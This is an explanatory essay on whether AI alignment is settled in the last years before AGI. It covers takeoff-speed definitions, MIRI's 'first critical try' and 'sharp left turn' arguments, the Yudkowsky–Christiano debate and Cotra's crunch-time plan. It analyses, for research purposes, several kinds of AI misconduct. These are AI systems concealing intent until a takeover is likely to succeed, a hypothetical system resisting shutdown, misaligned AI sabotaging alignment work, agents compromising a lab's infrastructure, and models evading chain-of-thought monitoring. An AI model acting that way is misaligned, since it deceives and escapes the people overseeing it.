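# Is AI alignment decided in the last years before AGI? The claim, the case against it, and what it implies about takeoff speed

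## What the claim says and how takeoff is measured

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. Much of the field is preparing for systems stronger than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. "Timelines" are estimates of how many years remain until AGI. "Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which might take days or decades.

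The final-phase claim, held by some researchers, is that whether advanced AI turns out aligned depends mainly on what people do in the last few years before the first AGI, when systems close to it exist to study and use. They reason that nobody can test an alignment method on a system that does not exist, and that near-AGI systems should be able to do a good deal of the research themselves. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls the final phase "crunch time", and others call it "the endgame" or "the last mile".

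### Three readings of the claim

In that form, the claim can mean three different things, and people switch between them without noticing. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* opens with a typical example, the remark one sometimes hears that most of the relevant safety work will happen at crunch time and that most work done now is marginal. Calling current work marginal is a judgement about its worth, which needs a separate argument from the forecast about how much of the work will happen later.

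If work is measured only in hours, most of what humans and AI systems do to align the first AGI may well happen in the final phase. Fields grow when their subject becomes urgent, and AI labour (research done by AI systems, counted in the years a skilled human would need for it) could increase the total much further. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, guessed that public concern during a slow takeoff might bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as the field had done before.

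A further claim is that an hour of late work is worth more than an hour of early work. *Slowing AI* reports that people commonly assert that time has more leverage shortly before developers deploy the critical models. Ord gave a reason he called nearsightedness, which is that threats are harder to see clearly the further off they are. Someone who does specific research decades ahead may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or may work hard on something that later tools would make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

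Ord thought late hours were worth more for direct technical research, but early hours were worth more for much other work. Training and correcting a field's course are more valuable the sooner they happen, and an early hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also benefits from an early start because it has serial depth, meaning that each stage must wait for the one before, so extra workers at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this last factor.

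The strongest reading of the claim, called decisiveness here, is that choices in the final phase settle the outcome almost regardless of what anyone did before. After any plausible earlier history, good choices from that point on would still lead to a good result, and bad choices to a bad one.

An early choice could decide whether alignment succeeds even if most of the work happens late. Suppose that 95% of all alignment work happens in the two years before AGI, but that ten years earlier the industry settled on a type of system whose internal workings nobody can read, and switching to another type would take a decade. The late researchers are numerous and able, but they fail because every method that would have worked depends on reading the system's internals. A few people arguing against the design when it was chosen could have changed the result. Conversely, one company's decision in the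 last month to deploy or wait could settle the outcome even if most alignment research were decades old.

### Total value and marginal value

Even if the final phase holds most of the value, one more researcher might do more good earlier. The total value of a period is what all the work in it achieves, but an extra researcher adds only the marginal value, meaning the value of one more unit of work, which tends to fall as more work is done.

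Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people will put 100 researcher-years into alignment before the final phase, and humans and AI systems together will put in 10,000 during it, so that 99% of the work comes late. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of effort on a problem adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra researcher-year then adds an amount roughly proportional to 1/x, where x is the total number of researcher-years going into that problem. If the early work goes into a problem that must be solved before the final phase begins, and the late work goes into a different but equally important problem, an extra researcher-year is worth about 100 times as much early as late.

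The result depends on how the two bodies of work combine. If early and late work add up on the same problem, an extra year contributes 1 part in 10,100 whether it comes early or late. If early work multiplies what late work yields, for example by supplying better concepts or tools, one more early year raises the product by 1%, while one more late year raises it by 0.01%. People who conclude that present work matters little because most work will come later are assuming that the two add, usually without saying so.

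Cotton-Barratt and Ord applied the same logic across takeoff scenarios. They expected far more safety work in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, so they advised researchers to aim their technical work at a fast takeoff, where an extra unit of work would count for more. But for general strategy, they advised pushing for a slow takeoff wherever anyone can influence the speed.

*Which questions can't we punt*, a recent essay on AI strategy, argues that if AI will make research labour abundant later, researchers should postpone the questions that can still be answered in time then. One commenter worked out how far uncertainty weakens this rule. If there is a 50% chance that later work on a question will exceed today's a hundredfold, and a 50% chance that no appreciable extra work will arrive, the value of working on it now falls by about half, which good fit between a person and a topic can easily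 outweigh. At a 90% chance of abundant later work, the value falls to about a tenth. The commenter doubted that anyone could justify more than 90% for many questions, since outsiders may lack access to the best systems, or AI may improve at engineering well before it improves at philosophy. A reply defending the essay accepted the arithmetic but put the probability higher in some cases.

### Two ways to measure takeoff

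How much anyone can do late depends partly on takeoff speed, which affects how much time there will be. The more direct measure of takeoff speed is elapsed time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure the time between the first near-human-level AI and an AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They call a takeoff fast if it lasts months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasts years or decades. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, quotes different bands from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A three-year takeoff is therefore slow on the first scale and moderate on the second, so "slow" is ambiguous unless the scale is given.

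In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano preferred a test that anyone could check against economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. The test is based on a picture in which weaker AI systems have already transformed the economy by the time very powerful ones appear.

A simple model, from a reply apparently by Christiano to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, shows which growth rates the test counts as slow. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output is fixed at 1, and AI output, *a*, grows by a factor of *k* every year. Total output doubles over the coming year once 1 + *ka* = 2(1 + *a*), or *a* = 1/(*k* − 2). If AI output triples each year, this happens when *a* = 1 and total output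 is 2. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81, so the total was barely above 1. Total output has therefore almost doubled in those four years, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the one-year doubling begins when *a* is only 1/8. Total output has then risen only about 12% in four years, so takeoff counts as fast. The dividing line is near a tripling of AI output each year.

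### Why critics distrust output

The essay that prompted this reply objected that AI might improve steadily for many years while remaining a small part of the economy, then come to dominate it shortly before reaching the level at which it transforms everything. Economic statistics would then show a fast takeoff even though the technology had developed slowly. The reply's author conceded much of this, raising his probability of a fast takeoff on his own test from 30% to between 40 and 50%. He added that the result may depend on how one values AI research relative to other kinds of thinking. If an hour of thought counts the same in every field, the measured takeoff could be fast. He thought a fast result fairly unlikely if accountants valued AI research by everything it will eventually be worth.

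Other critics object to measuring takeoff by economic output, because what matters for alignment is when people lose the ability to correct a mistake, and that could happen before growth accelerates. An AI system could gain political or military influence while most firms were still working out how to use it. European powers ruled much of the Americas by 1700, long before industrialisation sharply raised world output. The analogy is loose, and growth in parts of Europe had begun to quicken by then, but it shows that a decisive shift of power can come before an economic boom.

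A more technical problem is that price indices can hide large differences in technology. Suppose AI makes half of a fixed basket of goods ten times cheaper and leaves the other half alone. The basket now costs 55% of its old price. If the same half became ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket would still cost just over 50% of its old price.

The test is still useful because it is checkable and because a four-year doubling of world output would be strong evidence that people had years of experience with powerful AI, though the lack of such a doubling would be much weaker evidence that they had no such experience.

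### Speed, continuity and timelines

Continuity concerns the shape of progress rather than how long it takes. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past trends would predict. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. If a score has risen by two points a year and a single new system raises it by twenty, that is a ten-year discontinuity.

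Progress can be continuous and still fast, as when capability doubles every month on a steady trend. It can also be discontinuous and slow. For example, one breakthrough might bring AI to human level overnight, but each further step might then take years because it requires new chip factories. Christiano expects continuity because he thinks someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real thing, which doesn't imply how quickly one will follow the other. In what appears to be his reply on output, he raised his odds of a fast takeoff by the economic test while lowering his odds of an abrupt leap to under 10%.

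Continuity matters to the final-phase claim separately from speed. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* explains that making a system safe will probably involve using the previous generation of AI to help align it. This is more likely to work if the steps between generations are small, even if they come quickly.

Timelines are separate from takeoff speed. AGI could arrive in two years and take another twenty to become superintelligence, or arrive in thirty years and take a week. The two are often confused. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* describes its author's long-held belief that a "slow takeoff" is one that takes more calendar time, and points out that a smooth takeoff could be quicker. The likely reason is that useful weaker systems speed up the research that leads to stronger ones. Timelines can also affect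 the result of Christiano's test. If superintelligence is only a few years off, weaker systems may not have time to spread through the economy and double its output, which makes a "fast" result more likely.

### Which years the final phase covers

The final phase ends at AGI. Whether takeoff begins there, ends there or spans it depends on the definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure takeoff from the point where AI is near human level. If "AGI" means rough parity with humans across a wide range of tasks, the final phase ends by about the time takeoff starts. Under the stricter definition given at the outset, near-human systems come before AGI, so the early part of takeoff also falls within the final phase.

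A report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, measures takeoff over a different interval, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. That interval ends at AGI and may be nearly the same as the final phase. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts separate milestones, including AI that fully automates coding (an "Automated Coder") and superintelligence.

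| Measure | Starts | Ends | Where AGI falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final phase | Systems close to AGI exist | First AGI | At the end |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Near-human-level AI | AI far beyond humans in almost all areas | At or soon after the start |
| Open Philanthropy | AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI able to automate 100% | At the end |
| AI Futures Project (two of its milestones) | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | Probably in between |
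| Christiano | A four-year doubling of output | A one-year doubling of output | Not fixed |

Suppose AI takes six years to go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it, and then reaches superintelligence in two months. Takeoff would last six years by Open Philanthropy's measure, but only two months if counted from AGI onward. Researchers would have a long final phase before AGI and almost no time after it. So the argument that takeoff must be slow because late work matters may hold for the years before AGI and fail for the period after it.

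Some writers deliberately draw the boundary elsewhere. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, the endgame covers the last moments before people work with powerful AGI algorithms "(or even after)". A comment under *A note about differential technological development* treats the key variable as the length of the whole period from understanding the basic shape of what will lead to AGI up to strong superintelligence. It includes a guess that each doubling of this period could be worth roughly 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. *Which questions can't we punt* avoids the word AGI and measures labour instead. Its early period ends a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategy research reaches a hundred times today's level. Its guess for when that level will be reached is about five years from now, with a range of 1.5 to 15.

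Counting labour also avoids an objection raised in *AGI is not a milestone*, which argues that no capability threshold has the special significance people give to AGI. If that is right, the years before AGI have no clear end. The economist Tyler Cowen has already said of OpenAI's o3 that if you know AGI when you see it, he has seen it. Anyone who agrees with him must place the whole final phase before o3.

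## The view that one abrupt step decides the outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment for two decades, think success or failure depends on a single step, the first time anyone runs an AI system strong enough to kill or permanently overpower humanity. In their view, if the developers' alignment methods fail on that system, nobody gets to try again. Like the final-phase claim, this view puts the decisive moment late, but Yudkowsky and Soares think most of the work needed to survive that moment has to be finished well before it.

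### The first critical try

Yudkowsky calls this moment the "first critical try", and he sets a low bar for passing it. He would accept a powerful AGI that had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turned out to work. He considers the problem deadly because people have to find those methods without making any fatal mistakes.

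The argument starts from how developers shape the behaviour of AI systems today. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to AI extinction risk written mainly by Rob Bensinger, describes current systems as grown rather than designed. Developers train a network, see what it does wrong, adjust the training and try again. This works when failures do little damage, but developers can't let a system kill its operators in order to train it not to. All the trial and error therefore has to happen on systems too weak to do lasting harm.

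At some level of capability, a system gains a real chance of taking over. Its good behaviour before then gives little evidence of what it would do with that chance. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. A commenter under the essay imagined a satellite that runs one set of code in test mode and another after launch, where the engineers may only test the first. Fake takeover opportunities might help, but the commenter doubted that anyone could make them realistic enough to fool a superintelligence.

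Methods that worked on weaker systems may then fail, either because new problems appear or because old fixes stop working. One such problem is deception, where a system behaves well to mislead its developers. Yudkowsky reasons that if we guess, knowing nothing else, that deception appears about midway through the sequence of problems, then around half of superintelligence's alignment problems will appear only after deception has begun. Researchers can try to provoke the later problems early, in weak systems. For that to be enough, they would have to foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them realistically, and find solutions that still work in stronger systems.

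The failure is also irreversible, but Yudkowsky argues that competition would lead someone to take the step anyway. He guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Aligning a weak system and stopping there would therefore not help for long. Someone has to use a system powerful enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. He calls this a "pivotal act" and argues that any system capable of it is dangerous if misaligned. This part of the case is about politics rather than machine learning. If governments could hold every developer below the dangerous level for decades, which MIRI wants them to do, the critical try could be postponed.

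Few serious critics deny that there will be a first critical try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, but elsewhere he lists the lack of room for mistakes among the core difficulties of alignment. Christiano also agrees, but he objects that Yudkowsky often slides from "you have to get it right the first time" to "you can't learn anything from earlier failures". Yudkowsky grants that people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems, so the disagreement is over how much of it will still apply.

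### The sharp left turn

Soares has a more specific reason to expect alignment methods to fail at the worst time. His *A central AI alignment problem* argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment, so a system's skills keep working in situations unlike its training while its good behaviour does not. He expects some team's AI to become good enough at physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. It would not need special training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolution first selecting for skill at rocket engineering. He calls this leap the "sharp left turn". *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, traces the idea to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which also set out his case about the first critical try.

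Soares invents a company called OpenMind to show how the turn could surprise developers. It trains its systems in video games and simulations, where they learn to pursue goals that the operators describe in English. The systems let designated characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system's capabilities jump. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere, but its training to accept shutdown stops working, because a system that is switched off can no longer pursue its goal.

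Very different tasks all reward accurate beliefs and good planning, so training keeps pushing systems towards the same general skills. But those skills are compatible with almost any goal, and no comparable pressure pushes a system towards the goal its developers intended.

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left the most descendants, and so gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they invented contraception rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes. Yudkowsky adds that the link between what people wanted and what spread their genes broke in a burst near the end of a roughly 50,000-year human takeoff. The link had survived the arrival of farming some 40,000 years in, so an observer who had watched only those first 40,000 years would have been wrongly reassured.

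This is only one case, and AI developers have important advantages over evolution. Evolution couldn't foresee contraception, inspect a brain or retrain anyone, whereas developers can do versions of all three. Soares accepts that this gives them a better chance. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and attributes the disagreement partly to how much autonomy each side assumes AI systems have. People who supervise a system closely can keep correcting it as it meets new situations, but a system working alone for long periods gets no such correction. The review's conclusion is still mostly pessimistic.

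The sharp left turn does not require an AI that rewrites its own code. Soares points out that humans outperform other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to rewrite them. Evidence that self-improvement will be slow therefore doesn't refute his view.

It is hard to say what evidence would count against this view. Soares expects systems to do better and better on alignment tests before the sharp turn, so he doesn't treat good results as much evidence against it. He admits that people who are sceptical now are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. A better theory of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn, but he can't say in advance which thresholds. He may still be right, but the theory rules out little that anyone could observe beforehand, so his confidence has to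 rest on the evolutionary analogy and the reasoning about goals.

### A late test that needs early work

Soares thinks humanity probably has to master the science of general intelligence before it spends much time working with generally intelligent systems. Once AGIs exist, he expects humanity to wipe itself out by accident within a few years unless someone carries out a pivotal act. That would leave little time to learn from working with AGIs.

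On the MIRI view, the last step decides whether alignment succeeds, but it doesn't follow that work in the last years decides it, and MIRI thinks it mostly won't. Landing a spacecraft on another planet is similar. A few minutes decide whether the mission succeeds, but engineers do almost all the relevant work years earlier. If the heat shield were too thin, doubling the number of people in the control room on landing day would not help.

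MIRI thinks the work could take several generations of researchers, and some of it presumably has to be done in sequence. It also doubts that a well-funded crash programme would succeed, because too few people can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and whoever runs the programme would need that skill to hire them. It doesn't think developers can safely hand the problem to AI systems that are not themselves aligned, either. If all of this is right, even a very large effort adds little if it comes late.

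Early work could still change the result if more people worked on the hard parts of alignment. Soares rejects the idea that alignment is extraordinarily hard in a technical sense, and compares it to mastering any other scientific field. He is pessimistic because he believes almost nobody is working on the hard parts. In a follow-up, he goes through a range of current research proposals to explain why he thinks the central problem is neglected.

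On this view, a late choice not to take the step could still decide the outcome. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for frontier AI by tracking the hardware, confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance who can order a shutdown. Leaders could use that switch in the final month to avert a disaster that alignment researchers could no longer prevent. But they could do so only if governments had already built it, and MIRI warns against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when it will be too late.

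### Do weaker systems soften the step?

The leap would be less frightening if a slightly less dangerous system always came first and gave people a chance to learn. Yudkowsky has been arguing about this since a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Yudkowsky and Christiano met on a Discord server in September 2021. *MIRI Conversations*, a later retrospective, frames their meeting as "soft" against "hard" takeoff. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), begins with Yudkowsky answering *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage.

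Christiano argued there that the slightly worse AI he expects to come first would already transform the world, producing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the later AI would. He reasons that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could only transform it, and to make enormous profits for those six months.

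Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but says they need not have comparable effects. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower. Chimpanzees, he reckons, have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery and nowhere near 10% of our effect on the planet. He also expects regulation to blunt the effect of weaker AI, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when approval takes years.

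Christiano thinks the chimpanzee comparison is misleading because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers are trying to make AI useful, so they will add general reasoning as soon as it helps, while it is still weak. Yudkowsky replies that the comparison is evidence about which designs are possible, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. If a modest change to a chimpanzee-like brain produced something that could eventually build nuclear plants, then a modest change to an AI might produce a similar jump. This shows that a jump is possible but not that one is likely, and Christiano has shown why it might not happen, although optimising for usefulness doesn't guarantee that usefulness rises smoothly.

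His argument from concealment is harder to dismiss. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because it would get caught, but one that can hide everything may act. If a misaligned system would lose nine times as much from a failed takeover as it would gain from a successful one, it will attempt a takeover only once its chance of success passes 90%. If that chance rises from zero by one percentage point a month, people will see 90 months of good behaviour followed by an attack, even though the system's capability rose smoothly throughout.

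The example assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the system is a competent schemer from the start. MIRI itself says that the first AIs to plot against their evaluators are relatively bad at it. If so, people should catch clumsy attempts first. MIRI worries that observers will conclude from the clumsiness that there is nothing to fear.

Yudkowsky also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.999 others on average, the reaction dies out. If it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it. A tiny change in the pile can therefore make an enormous difference to the result, but the growth may still be slow. At 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 693 generations to double. That can be very quick in a nuclear pile, but if each generation were a month of AI research, one doubling would take about 58 years. The multiplier for AI would presumably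 keep rising as the systems improved, so growth would speed up, but crossing the threshold would not by itself make it abrupt.

This is close to Christiano's view. He expects AI to overtake humans at AI research when it is about as fast as they are, not thousands of times faster. AI might double the pace of the whole field, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that. He argues that if a system could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier another could have done so in a month and would have taken off first. Yudkowsky thinks AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month, or even an hour. The chain reaction is consistent with both views, depending on how long each round of improvement takes and how quickly the multiplier rises.

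Christiano and Yudkowsky have a more testable disagreement about whether investors will already be spending heavily on the approach that leads to AGI. Christiano explains the sudden progress of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, partly by a change from lone programmers to a large, well-funded laboratory. He thinks a change like that can't happen again once the industry has spent trillions. Yudkowsky replies that inventors often succeed with ideas close to, but outside, what investors are funding. For example, plenty of people were spending money on better ways to travel when the Wright brothers flew. Christiano concedes that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total AI research spending went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

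Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on. Christiano suggested that income from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, would climb quickly to a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. Christiano objected, fairly, that someone whose theory permits both shouldn't claim that past surprises proved him right. But steady growth in coding income wouldn't refute Yudkowsky, since he allows for an industry that grows smoothly until an unusual prototype ends it. Neither man seemed to fully grasp the other's view. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he thought in a different language, and Christiano says in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that he doesn't feel he really understands the fast-takeoff view.

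Much of the exchange is about economic impact, but what people can learn from precursors matters more for alignment. Researchers might learn what they need to know from a precursor that has no effect on the economy. For example, Enrico Fermi's team built many smaller nuclear piles that couldn't sustain a reaction, and used measurements from them to predict when the full-sized one would. The first critical pile worked safely on the first try, although its predecessors had produced no useful power. The analogy is limited because AI systems, unlike uranium, might behave differently when observed. Smooth progress also doesn't guarantee enough time to learn.

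### What a few years of human-level AI would change

MIRI claims that AI vastly outperforms humans at a task very soon after it can do the task at all. It says that AI in Go went from never beating the worst professionals to never losing to the best within a year. Commenters on MIRI's essay objected that AI had not improved that abruptly in chess, mathematics, essay writing or coding. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that correcting the claim to "within a handful of years" would substantially complicate the argument.

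Shlegeris argued that superintelligence will arrive in a very different world if AI about as good as humans at software engineering, AI research and other remote work exists for several years first. Everyone would be able to see that AI was extremely important. Researchers could use the human-level systems for alignment work, and study when such systems turn against their developers and what prevents it. They could also give these systems tasks too sensitive to trust to a superintelligence. The human-level systems might be misaligned, but people could probably control them. Shlegeris thought a three-year window made an AI takeover about a third as likely. He still put the overall chance of a takeover at around 35%. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response above 90%.

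One of the MIRI staff who had edited the essay doubted that the window changed the conclusion, and thought the window's advocates were too confident about what it would look like. Yudkowsky answered by comparing the problem to a city raising a dragon that will eventually be able to burn it down. The keepers can learn a lot from the baby dragon, but at some point they must rely on those lessons with an adult that could kill them all. He argued that this is true whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade.

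Shlegeris agreed that some risk always remains, but said this doesn't show that the lessons will probably fail, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He thought it mattered more whether AI systems start wanting to take over at about the same capability level as they become able to. If the motive appears much earlier, people can study it in systems too weak to succeed. If it appears much later, people will have highly capable systems that aren't plotting against them and can help. The danger is greatest if the motive and the ability arrive close together. The dragon analogy gives no reason to expect that, but fast progress would, because it shortens the time between them. So there is a critical try at any speed of progress, but the odds of passing it probably depend on the speed.

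Yudkowsky then illustrated his argument with numbers. Suppose two dozen things change between the safe systems and the dangerous ones. Researchers notice early signs of 12, and imagine and deliberately reproduce another 6. The last 6 take them by surprise, and a third of their solutions fail as a result. He concluded that everyone dies. Another commenter pointed out that this depends on how many of the solutions must work. Say there are six, each with an independent two-thirds chance of working. If all six must work, the chance of success is about 9%. If any one is enough, as when a single working alarm lets the operators shut the system down, it is about 99.9%. Real safeguards would fall somewhere in between, and their failures would not be independent, since one deceptive system might defeat several at once. Yudkowsky's example therefore does little to support his conclusion without a reason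 to think that every safeguard is essential.

He had a further objection that doesn't depend on the numbers. Even if researchers could discover a problem early, they might not look for it, or their company might carry on regardless. The outcome depends on what people actually learn in time, and he did not believe that today's companies would stop and test until they had found every problem they could. He did not think a couple more years of testing would be enough, but he granted that if they were, society might be able to gain those years by less drastic means than a worldwide shutdown.

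## The view that most useful work falls in the final phase

Researchers who expect the most useful alignment work to come late agree with MIRI that today's systems are too weak to reveal some of the worst problems. But they think there will be a period when AI is strong enough to reveal those problems and help solve them, but still too weak to take over. If that period lasts long enough, an hour of research during it should accomplish as much as many hours of research now.

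### Why late work might be worth more

Alignment researchers have already changed their minds once about what kind of system they would be aligning. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment work, recalling that agents trained from scratch in games had once seemed the likely path to AGI. Such agents would have known almost nothing about people, so researchers would have had to teach them what humans care about. Large language models learn much of this from human writing before anyone tries to align them. One commenter under the post guessed that research time is ten times as valuable during takeoff as before it, partly because some early assumptions about alignment had already turned out wrong and more probably would.

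Some methods also depend on features that only later systems have. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the example of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, looking for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. Nobody could have tested this before reasoning models existed, and OpenAI got its first convincing results with them only in mid-2023. By September 2026, Pachocki was reporting that the method was becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. If alignment methods become unreliable this quickly, late research has an advantage because its results are more recent, but even those results may stop holding before the final phase ends.

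On this view, visible danger should bring a surge of people and money, and something similar happened on a small scale in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and in August it found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The company paused some training for two weeks, restricted where Astra could run and expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% in computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Visible danger did move resources quickly, but monitoring catches bad behaviour in existing systems and doesn't by itself teach anyone how to align stronger ones.

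Proponents of this view expect the largest gain to come from AI labour. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers were running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday by mid-August, though that counts running time rather than useful output. Pachocki expects AI to contribute more than additional labour. He says the field has no satisfactory theory of how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, and he thinks anyone is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, one of the central problems in alignment probably can't be solved until the final phase.

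### Cotra's account of crunch time

Ajeya Cotra makes the fullest case for this view in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation (recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026). She led Open Philanthropy's grant-making for technical AI safety in 2024 and now works at METR, which tests what AI systems can do.

In Cotra's account, crunch time begins once AI has automated all or nearly all AI research at the leading company. Progress expected to take ten, twenty or thirty years might then happen in a year or two, or even six months. Her default guess is that a superintelligence nobody can control would arrive about twelve months after crunch time begins. AGI would probably arrive partway through, so her crunch time continues past the end of the final phase.

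At the start of that year the systems might not be very dangerous, but the company would have far more research labour than ever before. Cotra wants the company to move as much of that labour as possible from building better AI to protecting people from it. Each generation of automated researchers would work out how to control and align the next. These researchers would also patch software vulnerabilities before attackers found them, prepare defences against engineered diseases, and help rival governments reach agreements. Cotra points out that cars helped the police as well as criminals, though she accepts that AI will leave much less time to adapt.

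The plan depends on honest work from systems that nobody yet knows to be aligned. Cotra's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that alignment might be the worst job to give them, because a misaligned AI would have a motive to sabotage it. Cotra replied that the AI would have a similar motive to sabotage everything else on the list. For example, an AI that might one day want to threaten people with a bioweapon wouldn't want them to have good defences against disease. She is right about the motive, but sabotage may be easier to catch in some fields than in others. People can test a vaccine before they need it, but a flawed alignment method might pass every test until the first time that failure would be catastrophic.

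Cotra proposes combining monitoring, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and other safeguards until people can rely on what the systems produce. She thinks this step is crucial and unsolved. The research can go no faster than the checking if people check everything, but if they check little, they may hand power to systems that will misuse it.

She would much rather the transition took ten or twenty years than one, and she hopes for a pause just before it. She thinks that pause could be partial. By default nearly all AI labour would go into making better AI, and a complete stop would cut that share to zero, but companies could choose any share in between. She would also prefer gradual progress to a ten-year stop followed by a sudden advance. She thinks redirecting AI labour also answers the question of what people should do with the time a slowdown gives them.

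### When the plan would not work

Cotra thinks the plan needs a period when AI can transform safety research but can't yet escape control. People have to notice that period approaching, and it has to last at least six months or a year even if nobody slows down. The plan fails if AI becomes vastly superintelligent within days or weeks of reaching some threshold of generality, and people probably wouldn't notice that threshold until it was too late.

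Even a long enough window is useless if the AI systems available during it have the wrong skills. AI might become very good at AI research, or even at just one small part of it, such as making models learn from fewer examples, while remaining poor at everything else, including safety research. Wiblin objected that such a narrow system couldn't take over anything. Cotra answered that it could still stumble on a design for a system that could. People might know they had six months left, and then three, but have no AI that could help them.

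She has some reason to hope for better, because much safety research consists of the same kind of coding and experiments as other machine learning research. In 2025 AI was already greatly speeding up the work of her friends in safety research, but it helped much less with her own writing and grant decisions. She expects larger gaps in moral philosophy, negotiation and policy, where it is hard to tell quickly whether an answer is good. Systems that excel at AI research could train other systems to fill those gaps, but this would use up part of the window.

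Like Ord, Cotra thinks extra workers can't speed up everything. Deep theoretical problems have to be solved one step at a time, factories take time to build, and officials from the United States and China would still have to meet. So although she expects AI labour to be extremely valuable in the final phase, she wants people to start the slow tasks now, such as stockpiling protective equipment and getting governments used to the idea of an agreement to slow AI down.

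### Whether companies would redirect the labour

Cotra thinks companies will probably keep nearly all their AI labour on making AI more capable, because any company that switched while its rivals didn't could lose its lead. She considers this a more likely reason for the plan to fail than misaligned AI. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might put only 100 of them on safety. That might be more safety researchers than it had before, but the other 99.9% would be speeding up progress towards superintelligence.

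According to Cotra, the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI a growing role in making later AI safe, though some are more explicit than others about a crunch time. Wiblin adds in his summary of the interview that none of the companies had committed to a particular share of AI labour.

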